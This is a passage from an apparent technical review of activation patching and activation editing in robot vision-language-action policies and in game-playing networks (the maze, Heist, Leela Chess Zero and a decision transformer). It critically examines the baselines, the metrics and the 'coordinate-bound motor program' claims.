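Patching throughout a rollout requires a donor activation for every step. The simplest rule is to match steps by number. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* does this on VLAs by copying the activation at step $t$ of the donor run into step $t$ of the recipient run. If the recipient run lasts longer, the policy continues unmodified after the donor run ends. This affected fewer than 5% of the rollouts whose donor came from a different task. On one π0.5 suite, excluding the affected rollouts changed the result by at most one percentage point.

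That check covers only the end of a rollout, and two runs of equal length can still be out of sync in the middle. If the donor robot grasps a bowl at step 40 and the recipient robot reaches it at step 55, the patch closes the recipient's gripper 15 steps too early. A failure would then reflect the wrong timing, even if the activations were otherwise suitable.

Matching by phase instead uses the donor step at which the robot had made the same progress. *Robotic Spatiotemporal Editing* (2026) uses this rule to align a robot's execution with a reference motion, because execution speeds vary. A small network estimates progress $p$ from the current observation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Applied to patching, the matching donor step for recipient step $t$ would be

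$$s(t) = \arg\min_{s}\,\lvert p^{\text{donor}}_s - p^{\text{recipient}}_t \rvert$$

The progress estimate has to follow events such as the grasp, not just the fraction of time elapsed. If both runs in the example last 100 steps, the grasp comes at 40% of one and 55% of the other, so matching by elapsed time would repeat the mistake.

Published work on phase alignment is mostly meant for training or guiding robots, but some of it could help with patching. *BATCH* (2026), which aligns human and robot recordings, measures the share of matched frames that belong to the same phase and the difference in progress within it. Researchers could report both measures for their donor and recipient runs before interpreting a patch. Phase labels can be hard to obtain at scale. *PACE* (2026) detects phase boundaries automatically, and 307 of its 385 boundaries (79.7%) matched transitions marked by human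 annotators. That comparison used only successful rollouts on three tasks, and failed rollouts are probably harder to divide into phases.

Failures also break the assumption that progress only increases. If the robot drops the bowl, it has to return to an earlier phase. *Any2Act* (2026) tracks a robot's progress forward through a demonstration and needs a separate rollback rule for failed steps. The rule moves the match back to an earlier phase only if that phase fits clearly better than both the current match and every other candidate.

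A VLA's own activations may supply the progress estimate. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reads progress from them, but adding a 20% advance to this signal at the first layer did not change the progress read from later layers or shift the actions towards those from later in the task. The signal may be good enough for matching runs, although there is no evidence that the policy acts on it. It is safer to read it from a layer before the patch, because the patch could otherwise change the estimate that selects the next donor activation.

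With phase matching, a patch that stops the robot halfway through a task may also keep it stopped, because its progress stays at 0.5 and it keeps receiving the same donor activation. Under clock matching, the donor activations change over time, which may get the robot moving again. Running both versions would show whether a low success rate depends on the matching rule.

### Sharing the sampling noise

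In diffusion and flow policies, differences in sampling noise can look like an effect of the patch. Suppose the obstacle policy is a flow policy and the noise alone determines which side it chooses. If the patch does nothing but the original and patched runs use independent noise, the two runs still choose different sides in half of the pairs. Their commands differ by 0.6 in those pairs, so the average action distance is 0.3. With the same noise in both runs, the distance is zero.

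One noise sample is not enough, however, because a patch may change the outcome only when the noise leaves the policy nearly undecided about which side to take. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* therefore tests each ordered pair of inputs with eight noise samples and averages the effects. If the effects vary widely, their spread is also worth reporting, for the same reason as in the obstacle example.

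The donor run also needs the same noise as the run being patched. An action expert's activations depend on both the scene and the noise it is removing, so patching from a donor with different noise transfers the effects of both. Sharing the noise works best for a single action chunk. In a full rollout, the experimenter can reuse the noise for each successive chunk, but once one run gets ahead of the other, they receive the same noise at different parts of the movement.

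### When a component's effect depends on the rest of the network

An experimenter can patch in two directions. Noising writes an activation from an altered run into the original run, and denoising writes an original activation into the altered run. Let $Y(x)$ be the output on input $x$, and $Y(x, M(x'))$ the output when component $M$ takes its activation from input $x'$. For an original input $a$ and an altered input $a'$, the two effects are

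$$\text{noising} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{denoising} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines the interaction as the effect of noising minus the effect of denoising. Suppose a robot brakes only if its camera and its distance sensor both detect an obstacle. Both detect one in the original run, and neither does in the altered run. Removing the camera's signal from the original run (noising) stops the braking, an effect of 1. Adding it to the altered run (denoising) changes nothing, an effect of 0, so the interaction is 1. If either sensor were enough to trigger the brake, noising would have an effect of 0 and denoising an effect of 1, so the interaction would be −1.

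Denoising and noising can give very different results in language models. In GPT-2 small, one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) helps the model choose the right name in a sentence. Its average effect on the logit difference was 2.575 with denoising and 0.294 with noising. Components can also interact. Replacing the activations of 26 heads important to the task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68.

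The choice of baseline partly determines how much the interaction matters. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of how far the component's activation moves, how far the activations that bypass it move, and how sharply the output curves in between. When the altered prompt only swapped the names, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.919. When the altered prompt contained no repeated name, the correlation fell to 0.509. Pairs of similar prompts therefore give more consistent rankings, and substituting activations from random other runs is more vulnerable to interactions. Noising and denoising can't be compared this way when the baseline is the dataset mean, because no single input produces the mean and so there is no altered run to patch back into.

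Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested only language models, but the decomposition is arithmetic, so it applies to any policy that allows both patches. The interaction is exactly zero if a patch replaces everything that later layers read, such as the Atari network's whole layer of 512 neurons. If the patch covers only some of those neurons, the others still carry information past it, so the interaction may not be zero. The same applies to most patches in VLAs, which are transformers, because their residual streams let information bypass nearly every component.

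There is indirect evidence that interactions matter in some VLAs. Wulff and Cangelosi compared activation patching with attribution patching, which uses less compute because it estimates each effect from a gradient, assuming the output changes linearly with the activations. The correlation between the two methods' results was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. The output of π0.5 therefore appears to respond strongly nonlinearly to changes in its activations, which is one condition for large interactions. But they changed only one layer at a time, so the comparison doesn't measure interactions directly.

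The effect measure can also create an interaction by itself. Suppose two components each add 1 to a command, and the measure is the squared change in the command. Each contributes 1 alone, but together they contribute 4, so there is an interaction of 2 even though the policy is linear. The squared-error loss that Wulff and Cangelosi use has this property. The trajectory shift $E$ introduced earlier does not, because it is linear in the trajectory.

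*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* already collects the data needed to measure interactions in VLAs. It tests every pair in both directions, with each input serving once as donor and once as recipient. For type B pairs, which differ only in the instruction, the interaction in units of $E$ is the difference between the two directions' values. The study's layer-by-layer results average the two directions, which hides this difference, but the directions could be separated without new rollouts.

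### Which baseline suits which question

| Question | Suitable baseline | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Which fact does an activation carry? | Paired scenes with several different edits | Patch in both directions and repeat with several noise samples |
| Does the policy need an activation that fits the current situation? | Random other runs, matched by phase | Keep one donor per rollout and report the spread of outcomes |
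| Can an engineer delete a component? | Zero, or the mean if a constant can replace the component | Run full rollouts |
| Does the wording of an instruction affect the action? | An instruction that names another visible object or direction | Compare with a synonym |
| Can the policy act without an instruction? | An empty instruction | Compare with meaningless text of the same length |
| Is the effect specific to one direction in the activations? | Random directions of equal size | Add rescaled differences between unrelated natural activations |
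| How precise does an activation have to be? | Added noise of increasing size | Compare the noise with the activation's natural variation |

Zero is a suitable substitute when an engineer wants to know what deleting a component would do, even if the policy would not normally produce that value. Deleting a component that adds its output to the residual stream has exactly the same effect as setting that output to zero. For other questions, results are usually easier to interpret when the substitute is a value that the policy produces on its own.

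A language-free policy on a real robot has no instruction or simulator state to edit, so the best general choice is probably to substitute activations from random other runs, matched by phase. This can show that an activation matters, but it seldom shows which fact the activation carries.

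## Patching and editing activations in game-playing agents

Paired scenes are easy to produce in games, and the best-known patching experiments on policies without language use mazes, grid worlds and chess. Most of this early work dates from 2023 and 2024, and the models are small, with at most 109 million parameters. Later studies have changed how some of the results should be interpreted.

### Channels that track the cheese

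The maze network moves a mouse through a maze that contains a piece of cheese. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first described their experiments on it in a blog post. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a paper with the same title as the post, added measurements. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It receives a 64 × 64 colour image of the whole maze, has no memory, and chooses between four directions and standing still.

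During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When it is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues call the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate the "decision square". In about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the maze. Turner and colleagues compared this layer's activations with and without cheese, and looked through the channels that differed. Channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere, and its positive values moved when they moved the cheese. They found ten more such channels by eye.

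To test these eleven channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a run on a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the patch should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should redirect the mouse when it isn't. As a control, they patched eleven other channels in the same way.

| Channels replaced | Measure | Donor cheese in the same place | Donor cheese in another place |
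|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | Share of mazes where the most likely move at the decision square changed | 11% | 40% |
| Eleven cheese channels | Average change in move probabilities over all squares | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | Average change in move probabilities over all squares | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first row covers 200 mazes and the other two cover 30. The averages over all squares are probably small because most squares lie in corridors, where the cheese hardly affects which way to go. In the control channels, the location of the donor's cheese made almost no difference.

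The hypothesis is only roughly right, however. A channel that depended only on the cheese's location would score zero in the "same place" column, no matter how strongly it influenced the moves. The eleven channels must therefore also carry other information about the maze.

### Moving the mouse with one activation

Turner and colleagues also redirected the mouse without a donor run. They clamped one of the layer's 32,768 activations, at a chosen position in channel 55, to +5.5, a large value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked reliably for targets in the upper right and less well elsewhere. Clamping channel 88 had much the same effect, but clamping channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze.

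Mini and colleagues measured this on mazes from which they had removed the cheese. For a target $n$ moves from the start, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the edited policy makes the correct move $a_i$ at square $s_i$. Over all targets in 13 × 13 mazes, $P$ averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with a smaller edit (+1.0) to all eleven channels.

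These figures don't measure how often the mouse reaches the target. If every move on a ten-move path has a probability of 0.647, the mouse follows the path without a pause or detour only $0.647^{10} \approx 1.3\%$ of the time. At 0.695, it does so 2.6% of the time. The mouse can also reach the target after pausing or turning back, so its success rate must be higher than these percentages, but we can't calculate by how much from $P$ alone.

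Retargeting was less likely to succeed the further the target was from the route between the start, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner. At every distance, though, the edited policy was more likely to reach the target than the unmodified policy. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, which Mini and colleagues take as evidence that circuits outside the eleven channels also track the cheese. Another possible reason is that a single hand-set value poorly approximates those channels' activations when the cheese is really there. Copying the channels' activations from a run with cheese at the target would help separate the two explanations.

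### Subtracting the cheese

A third experiment used the difference between two runs. With the mouse at its starting square, Turner and colleagues recorded the activations $h_1$ with cheese and $h_0$ without it. They then subtracted the difference, which they call the cheese vector, from the activations at every square of the maze. At the starting square this is ordinary patching, because

$$h_1 - (h_1 - h_0) = h_0$$

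At any other square, the result no longer equals the activations from a maze without cheese, so the outcome is not guaranteed.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector had almost no effect. As a control, Turner and colleagues added random numbers of similar size to the activations, which made the mouse's movements incoherent. The mouse could still find its way to the top right when they used the cheese vector instead.

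A vector from one maze also worked in another, but usually only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. This suggests that subtracting the vector mostly removes the signal for cheese at one particular place. It would also explain why adding the vector does little, since the network already detects the cheese. In a few mazes, though, the mouse behaved differently than it did without cheese, so this explanation is incomplete.

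The posts describe the cheese channels as part of the network's "motivation". A commenter objected that channel 55 might simply record where the cheese is. Retargeting cannot distinguish between these descriptions, because changing either a recorded location or a goal would redirect the mouse.

The pull towards the corner does not depend on cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a network from the same family using saliency maps and activation maps. In one maze without cheese, the network gave "up" a probability of more than 80%. In another, where the path to the corner began with a step left, it gave "left" a probability of 96%. These are single examples, but they are consistent with the larger samples.

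### An agent with several targets

A network that has only one object to find can dedicate channels to it. Researchers later tested whether the same holds in Heist, a related game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks and takes a gem. They trained a smaller network, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, and did not find a dedicated channel for each object.

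In one experiment, they repeated the same walk through a T-shaped maze with a different object at the end each time. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. As the player moved, each channel's average activation followed nearly the same curve for every object, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the two layers they examined.

They then put the four objects at the ends of a cross-shaped maze without locks, so that the player could go straight to any of them. The unmodified agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time, although it no longer had to follow the usual order. To redirect it, the researchers added the same constant to every activation in a layer, without using a donor run, and counted which object it collected first.

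| Layer | Constant added | First object collected |
|---|---|---|
| Late layer (conv4a) | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| Late layer (conv4a) | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| Late layer (conv4a) | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| Earlier layer (conv2a) | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |

The researchers propose that negative activations mark the areas the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end, as the agent collected the objects. If so, adding a positive constant would imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. But this does not explain why a negative constant leads the agent to the red key, or why a positive one does so in the earlier layer. The researchers could not predict which constant would produce which target. Adding random values of the same average size would be a useful control, because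 it would show how much any large disturbance changes the agent's choice.

Stronger evidence comes from setting the activations to zero in the regions around three of the four arms. The agent then always went to the remaining arm, although all four paths were still open. Zero is within the natural range, since it is close to the value a region takes after the agent has collected its object. When the researchers shuffled the objects, the agent still went to the arm whose region had not been set to zero, and 13 of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce the effect.

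SAEs on two of the layers did not find separate features for the four objects either, although the policy performed about as well with the SAEs' reconstructions as with its own activations. The cheese channels may therefore exist because that game has a single target. But the Heist results come mostly from one saved version of one network, and the difference in network size could also explain the different results.

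### Future moves in a chess network

The most carefully controlled of these patching experiments is on Leela Chess Zero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the program's policy network represents moves it might make later. The full program searches through possible continuations, but the study used only the policy network, which chooses a move in a single forward pass.

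The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The activations for h4 in one position therefore correspond to those for h4 in any other, regardless of what occupies the square. Camera images, as described earlier, lack this alignment. The final layer also keeps the squares separate, since a move's score depends only on the final activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands.

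Leela normally receives the last eight positions as input, and it is hard to generate a convincing altered history. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further to play from the current position alone, with no loss of strength.

They started from 900,000 chess puzzles with a single winning move, and used a much weaker network of 390,000 parameters to remove the easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's moves at most 10% probability and Leela gave each at least 50%. They also required the weak network to find the opponent's reply likely, so that the continuation was predictable. This left about 22,500 puzzles. For each one, they generated an altered board as follows:

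1. Make a few hundred candidates, each by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square, and discard illegal positions.
2. Keep those in which Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
3. Discard those that lower the weak network's log odds for that move by more than 0.2, because the reason is often obvious, such as a pawn that now attacks the landing square.
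4. Discard those that make the position much better for the player, because a new and stronger move may simply have displaced the old one.
5. From the rest, choose the board that changes the weak network's move probabilities the least.

Jenner and colleagues copied the activations of one square at one layer from the altered board (the donor) to the original (the recipient) and measured how much the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fell.

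In the main example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. Patching h6 had the largest effect in early layers and patching g6 in late layers, as expected, since the input was altered at h6 and the output is the knight's move to g6. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although it is neither the altered square nor part of the first move.

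The pattern held across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the square of the player's second move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle, which averaged 0.55 and would reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison is strict because it sets one square chosen in advance against the best of 61. The filters guarantee that the altered board changes Leela's choice, but they do not determine which squares carry the change.

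The team also found an attention head that appears to connect the two moves. Each attention head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 pairs of squares. In this head, zeroing only the weight from the second move's square to the first move's square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

However, the filters favour puzzles with sacrifices. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece the player has just moved, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. In the remaining 17%, all the effects were weaker and the single weight mattered less than the other 4,095 together. The experiment shows that Leela uses information about future moves in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

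### What later studies found in Leela

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the patching to the player's third and fourth moves. The squares of these moves also affected the choice of the first move, but the effect varied greatly in size with the type of puzzle. The attention head from the earlier study stood out when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the player's second move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, altering squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose the other.

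A more serious qualification is that the network can represent the right continuation and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a version of the logit lens to Leela to rank chess moves at every layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. When they repeated the patching on these puzzles, the square of the player's second move was again unusually important, though the effects were somewhat smaller.

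Sandmann and colleagues noticed that late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and tested this by editing the activations at layer 13. They calculated a direction that makes the policy put more weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and subtracted it at half the typical size of the activations, which requires no donor run. The solve rate on 10,000 general puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, and the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. Random directions, tuned in the same way, helped much less. The edit also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved. A large patching effect therefore shows that an activation influences the odds of a move, but later layers can still give other considerations more weight.

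Intervening on plans also works in a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) summarises work on a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. Simple classifiers could predict its moves from the hidden state about 50 steps ahead, and editing the hidden state changed its later behaviour.

### States and actions as tokens

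A decision transformer works more like a language model, although its tokens are not words. It predicts the next action from a target reward, the current observation and sometimes earlier observations and actions. In early 2023, researchers analysed one with a single layer and two attention heads in a grid world, where the player has to reach a green square and receives a reward of −1 for hitting a wall or a moving obstacle. The version they analysed receives only the target reward and the current view of 7 × 7 squares.

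They had removed the network's normalisation steps, so they could split the difference between the scores for "forward" and "right" into exact contributions, as in direct logit attribution. The game gives each square a number for its object and another for its colour. For the square directly ahead, the contribution was 0.27 times the object number minus 0.742 times the colour number:

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Contribution to "forward" over "right" |
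|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This part of the network steers the player away from walls but very slightly favours walking into an obstacle, so another component must prevent collisions. To find it, the researchers replaced the output of one component at a time with its mean. Replacing one head's output made the player walk into obstacles even with a target reward of 0.9, and replacing the other's made it enter the goal with a target of −1, when it should have stayed away. Using zero instead of the mean gave similar results.

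The researchers considered this a proof of concept, and the evidence comes from selected positions. The object numbers also create a problem that word tokens do not have, because an obstacle's number is three quarters of the goal's. A network that learns to avoid large numbers therefore also tends to avoid the goal, as early versions did. Patching is less precise here than in chess because the whole view is a single token. Copying that token from a donor run replaces all 49 squares at once, so varying one object requires editing the view itself.

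### Grids, discrete moves and editable scenes

The games' grid layout seems to have helped these experiments most. In the maze, Heist and Leela networks, a position in the activations corresponds to a position in the game, so the researchers could guess which activations to edit and choose a target position without first decoding the whole layer. With a wrist camera on a robot arm, this correspondence breaks whenever the arm moves.

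Discrete moves made the effects easier to measure. A single forward pass is a meaningful test at a decision square or in a puzzle with one winning move. The Leela experiments did not run whole games, so they do not show how an edit during play would affect the game's result.

Researchers could make controlled comparisons because they could edit the game states exactly. Jenner and colleagues could search hundreds of altered boards for one with a subtle but decisive change, and Turner and colleagues could keep the cheese in place while changing the rest of the maze.

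*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) patched activations in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, as it navigated a grid. The activations came from runs where the player or the goal was in a different place, so a different move was best. Patching a single layer changed the chosen action in none of 456 runs, while patching all layers always changed it. In 144 control runs where the best move stayed the same, patching never changed the action.

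The single-layer patches may have appeared to have no effect because the information is stored in many places or because later layers compensated for the edit. Recording only the chosen action can also hide smaller effects, so measuring the log odds would show whether the patches did nothing.

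## Replacing activations throughout a robot's attempt at a task

A chess puzzle can turn on a single move, but a robot arm needs a long series of commands to put a bowl on a plate. To redirect it for the whole task, an experimenter has to patch every forward pass. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* calls this activation injection. The researchers run a policy on task A, the source, and record its activations at every step of a successful rollout. Then they give the same policy task B, the destination, with B's objects and instruction, and overwrite its activations with the recorded ones:

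$$h_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow h_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer and $t$ is the step. In π0.5, the main experiment overwrites all 50 action positions in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, the last two of its 18 layers (numbered from 0).

The researchers reasoned that a policy with a concept of its task would still use the visual input from B's scene, whereas a policy that replays a movement would send the robot to where A's object had been. They report the second outcome and conclude that fine-tuned VLAs contain "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to fixed places in the robot's workspace.

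### Scoring an injected rollout

The main measure compares each action of the injected run, $a_t$, with the actions of unmodified runs of A and B at the same step:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B), \qquad \text{override rate} = P\big(\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\big|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\big)$$

The override rate is the share of cases in which the action resembles A's more than B's, after leaving out near-ties. The formula counts steps, although the paper often describes the results as shares of rollouts. Some results also have a version that includes the near-ties, or one that compares the velocity of the robot's hand (its end effector) instead of the full action:

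| Policy | Rollouts | Success on task B | Override rate | With near-ties | Hand velocity, with near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% | – |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | – | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% | – |

For X-VLA, 60% of the steps are near-ties, so the 99.8% applies only to the other 40%. If the near-ties had split evenly between A and B, including them would have given about 70%. The reported 39.5% is roughly the result expected if almost none of them favours A.

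A near-tie can occur even when the injection works. Suppose A's action is (0.1, 0, 1) and B's is (0, 0.1, 1), where the last number closes the gripper. Their cosine similarity is 0.99, so even a perfect copy of A's action would score $\Delta_t = 0.01$ and count as a near-tie. For most of X-VLA's steps, the measure doesn't show which task the robot is following.

GR00T's result depends even more on the measure, with an override rate of 57.0% for the full action but 6.7% for hand velocity. Hand velocity was available for only 180 of its 270 rollouts, but the missing data cannot explain the drop, because the rate would have been only 38% even if all 90 missing rollouts had counted as overrides. The full action also includes rotation and the gripper, so GR00T's commands may have resembled A's in those respects while the hand moved differently. Its override rate also varies by suite, from 85.6%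 on LIBERO-Goal to 33.3% on the long tasks.

SmolVLA's 52.1% averages two experiments, one injecting into the action expert (78.6%) and the other into the vision-language model (25.6%). Only the first is comparable with π0.5's 99.6%. The paper attributes SmolVLA's lower rate to the way its two parts alternate. But in SmolVLA the injection, like the SAE reconstructions, replaces only the feed-forward block's output, so much of task B's own activation remains. That could lower the rate in any architecture.

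A high override rate also doesn't mean the robot repeats task A, because an action with a similarity of 0.3 to A's and 0.1 to B's counts as an override. The researchers therefore compared whole paths with dynamic time warping, which allows for differences in speed. By this measure, 87.0% of 338 π0.5 rollouts were closer to A's path than to B's, but only 45.8% of the 24 rollouts on long tasks were, which the researchers attribute to differences in path length. In an earlier draft of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, the robots moved an object by more than 5 mm in 68–80% of injected rollouts, but the object belonged to task B.

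### The injected policy copies its output

Injecting into π0.5's last layer leaves the policy almost nothing to compute. Only a normalisation step and a matrix come after layer 17. They turn its activations into a velocity $v_k$ at each of the ten steps that convert noise into an action chunk. In the unmodified run of task A, which started from noise $\epsilon^A$, the result was

$$a^A = \epsilon^A + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k^A$$

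The injection forces the same velocities in task B, which starts from its own noise $\epsilon^B$:

$$a = \epsilon^B + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k^A = a^A + (\epsilon^B - \epsilon^A)$$

Task B's images, instruction and joint readings have no influence on this result. The policy outputs A's recorded action plus the difference between the two noise samples. Overwriting layer 16 as well doesn't change the result, because layer 16's output is used only by layer 17, and the experiment discards layer 17's own output.

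An appendix to the paper gives the same formula and confirms it in simulation. With the source run's noise, the injected policy reproduced the source action exactly. With fresh noise, the errors had lengths of 2.18 and 3.73, compared with 1.03 for the action itself. Errors of about this size are expected, because two independent noise samples for a seven-number action typically differ by $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.7$.

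The simulated experiments used fresh noise, so the robots received A's commands with large random errors. These errors favour neither task on average, so the override rate can still approach 100%. The 99.6% rate may therefore be close to what replaying a noisy recording of A's commands would produce. The experiments lack a baseline that plays A's recorded commands in B's scene without running the policy.

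Starting the robot's hand 10 cm further to the left would be another good test. In simulation, π0.5's position commands are displacements, so copied commands would take the hand to a point 10 cm left of the recorded place, whereas a program tied to absolute coordinates would still take it to the recorded place. The researchers acknowledge that they did not distinguish absolute coordinates from coordinates relative to the scene. Doing so would require shifting the whole simulated world.

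OpenVLA-OFT's results are also inconclusive. The 96.4% pools six settings, which inject into layer 0, 8, 16, 24, the last layer or all layers. On LIBERO-Goal the pooled rate is 100%, so injecting into layer 0 alone must also have worked there. The researchers overwrote every position unless the two runs had sequences of different lengths, in which case they overwrote only the action positions. OpenVLA-OFT processes images, text and actions in one stack, so overwriting every position in an early layer gives all later layers task A's scene and instruction. Success at layer 0 would be impressive if only the action positions had been overwritten, but the paper does not report how often that happened.

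### The physical arm

The researchers repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and the unmodified policy succeeded in 160 of 210 rollouts. They then exchanged activations between two of the tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. This time they reused the source run's noise. The table shows how often the arm performed the source task:

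| Condition | Stacking activations during the toy task | Toy activations during the stacking task |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of equal size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight remaining toy rollouts, the arm first reached for the toy and turned to something else only after failing to grasp it.

The researchers then moved the source task's object 10–15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 rollouts, the arm went to the old position, where it usually closed its gripper on nothing. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but with the colours in the wrong order.

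Copying would produce this result. With matched noise, the injected policy outputs the recorded commands, which do not adjust when an object has moved. The result for the unmodified policy is more informative. Given the source task's instruction, it reached for the moved object, so it evidently uses its cameras to decide where to go, at least for displacements of this size. The paper attributes the coordinate locking to the injected program, yet it also uses the injection results to explain why VLAs fail when objects move.

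Such failures do occur on LIBERO-PRO, a version of the benchmark with objects in new positions, where π0.5's success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38%. This is behavioural evidence that LIBERO-trained policies depend heavily on familiar positions, but the injection experiments do not show that stored movement programs are the cause.

### Which controls address copying

Random directions of the same length produced no override beyond chance in simulation. Across 200 rollouts, the injected actions resembled A's more than B's 45.5% of the time. The override therefore depends on the content of the recorded activations, not just on the size of the disturbance. But this control can't rule out that the recorded activations simply copy A's commands, because random activations don't contain those commands and would fail to produce an override in that case too.

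The half-strength control mixes the policy's own activation with the recorded one, as $(1-\alpha)h + \alpha h^A$. The researchers ran 35 rollouts at each strength:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Rollouts closer to A | Success on task B | Similarity to A's actions | Similarity to B's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 19 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
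| 0.75 | 35 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 35 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The researchers conclude that the injection biases the movement gradually rather than switching on a program. Mixing finished commands could have the same effect, so this control doesn't rule out copying. The fall in similarity to A above half strength also fits the copying explanation. At half strength, the policy's own activations can still remove some of the noise, but at full strength they have no influence, so all the extra noise remains.

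In one test with 54 rollouts per condition, shuffling the recorded steps lowered the override rate only from 100% to 87.0%. Shuffling should destroy a movement program, because the robot would receive grasping and lifting activations in random order, so this result mainly shows that the override rate barely depends on whether the movement makes sense. The rate stayed at 54 of 54 when fine-tuning used 10% of the data instead of all of it, which is also expected from copying.

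Injecting into an earlier layer of the action expert would be a better test, because the later layers could still use task B's images. The paper reports no π0.5 paths for such an experiment. Its success rates on task B after injection into the vision-language model don't help either. On LIBERO-Goal, using the other task's instruction without any injection had already lowered success from 91.5% to 0.0%, so the injection could hardly lower it further.

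A separate experiment on the vision-language pathway avoids copying. The researchers replaced the instruction with a meaningless filler of the same length, then edited one layer of π0.5's vision-language model at the instruction's positions. The action expert still had to produce every command from the live scene. They counted how often the robot completed the chosen task:

- True instruction, no edit: 139 of 150.
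- Filler, no edit: 12 of 150.
- Filler, with the activations replaced by their averages under the true instruction: 137 of 150.
- Filler, with a single direction added at layer 2: 113 of 150.
- Filler, with a random direction of the same size: 6 of 150.
- Filler, with the edit for another task: 2 of 150.

Edits to one layer also worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. These results are good evidence that early language activations can set the robot's goal for a whole rollout. They do not show whether the goal is an object or a place, because the scene stayed the same. Moving the object after making the same edit would test this directly and improve greatly on the displaced-object experiment.

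### The language-free control

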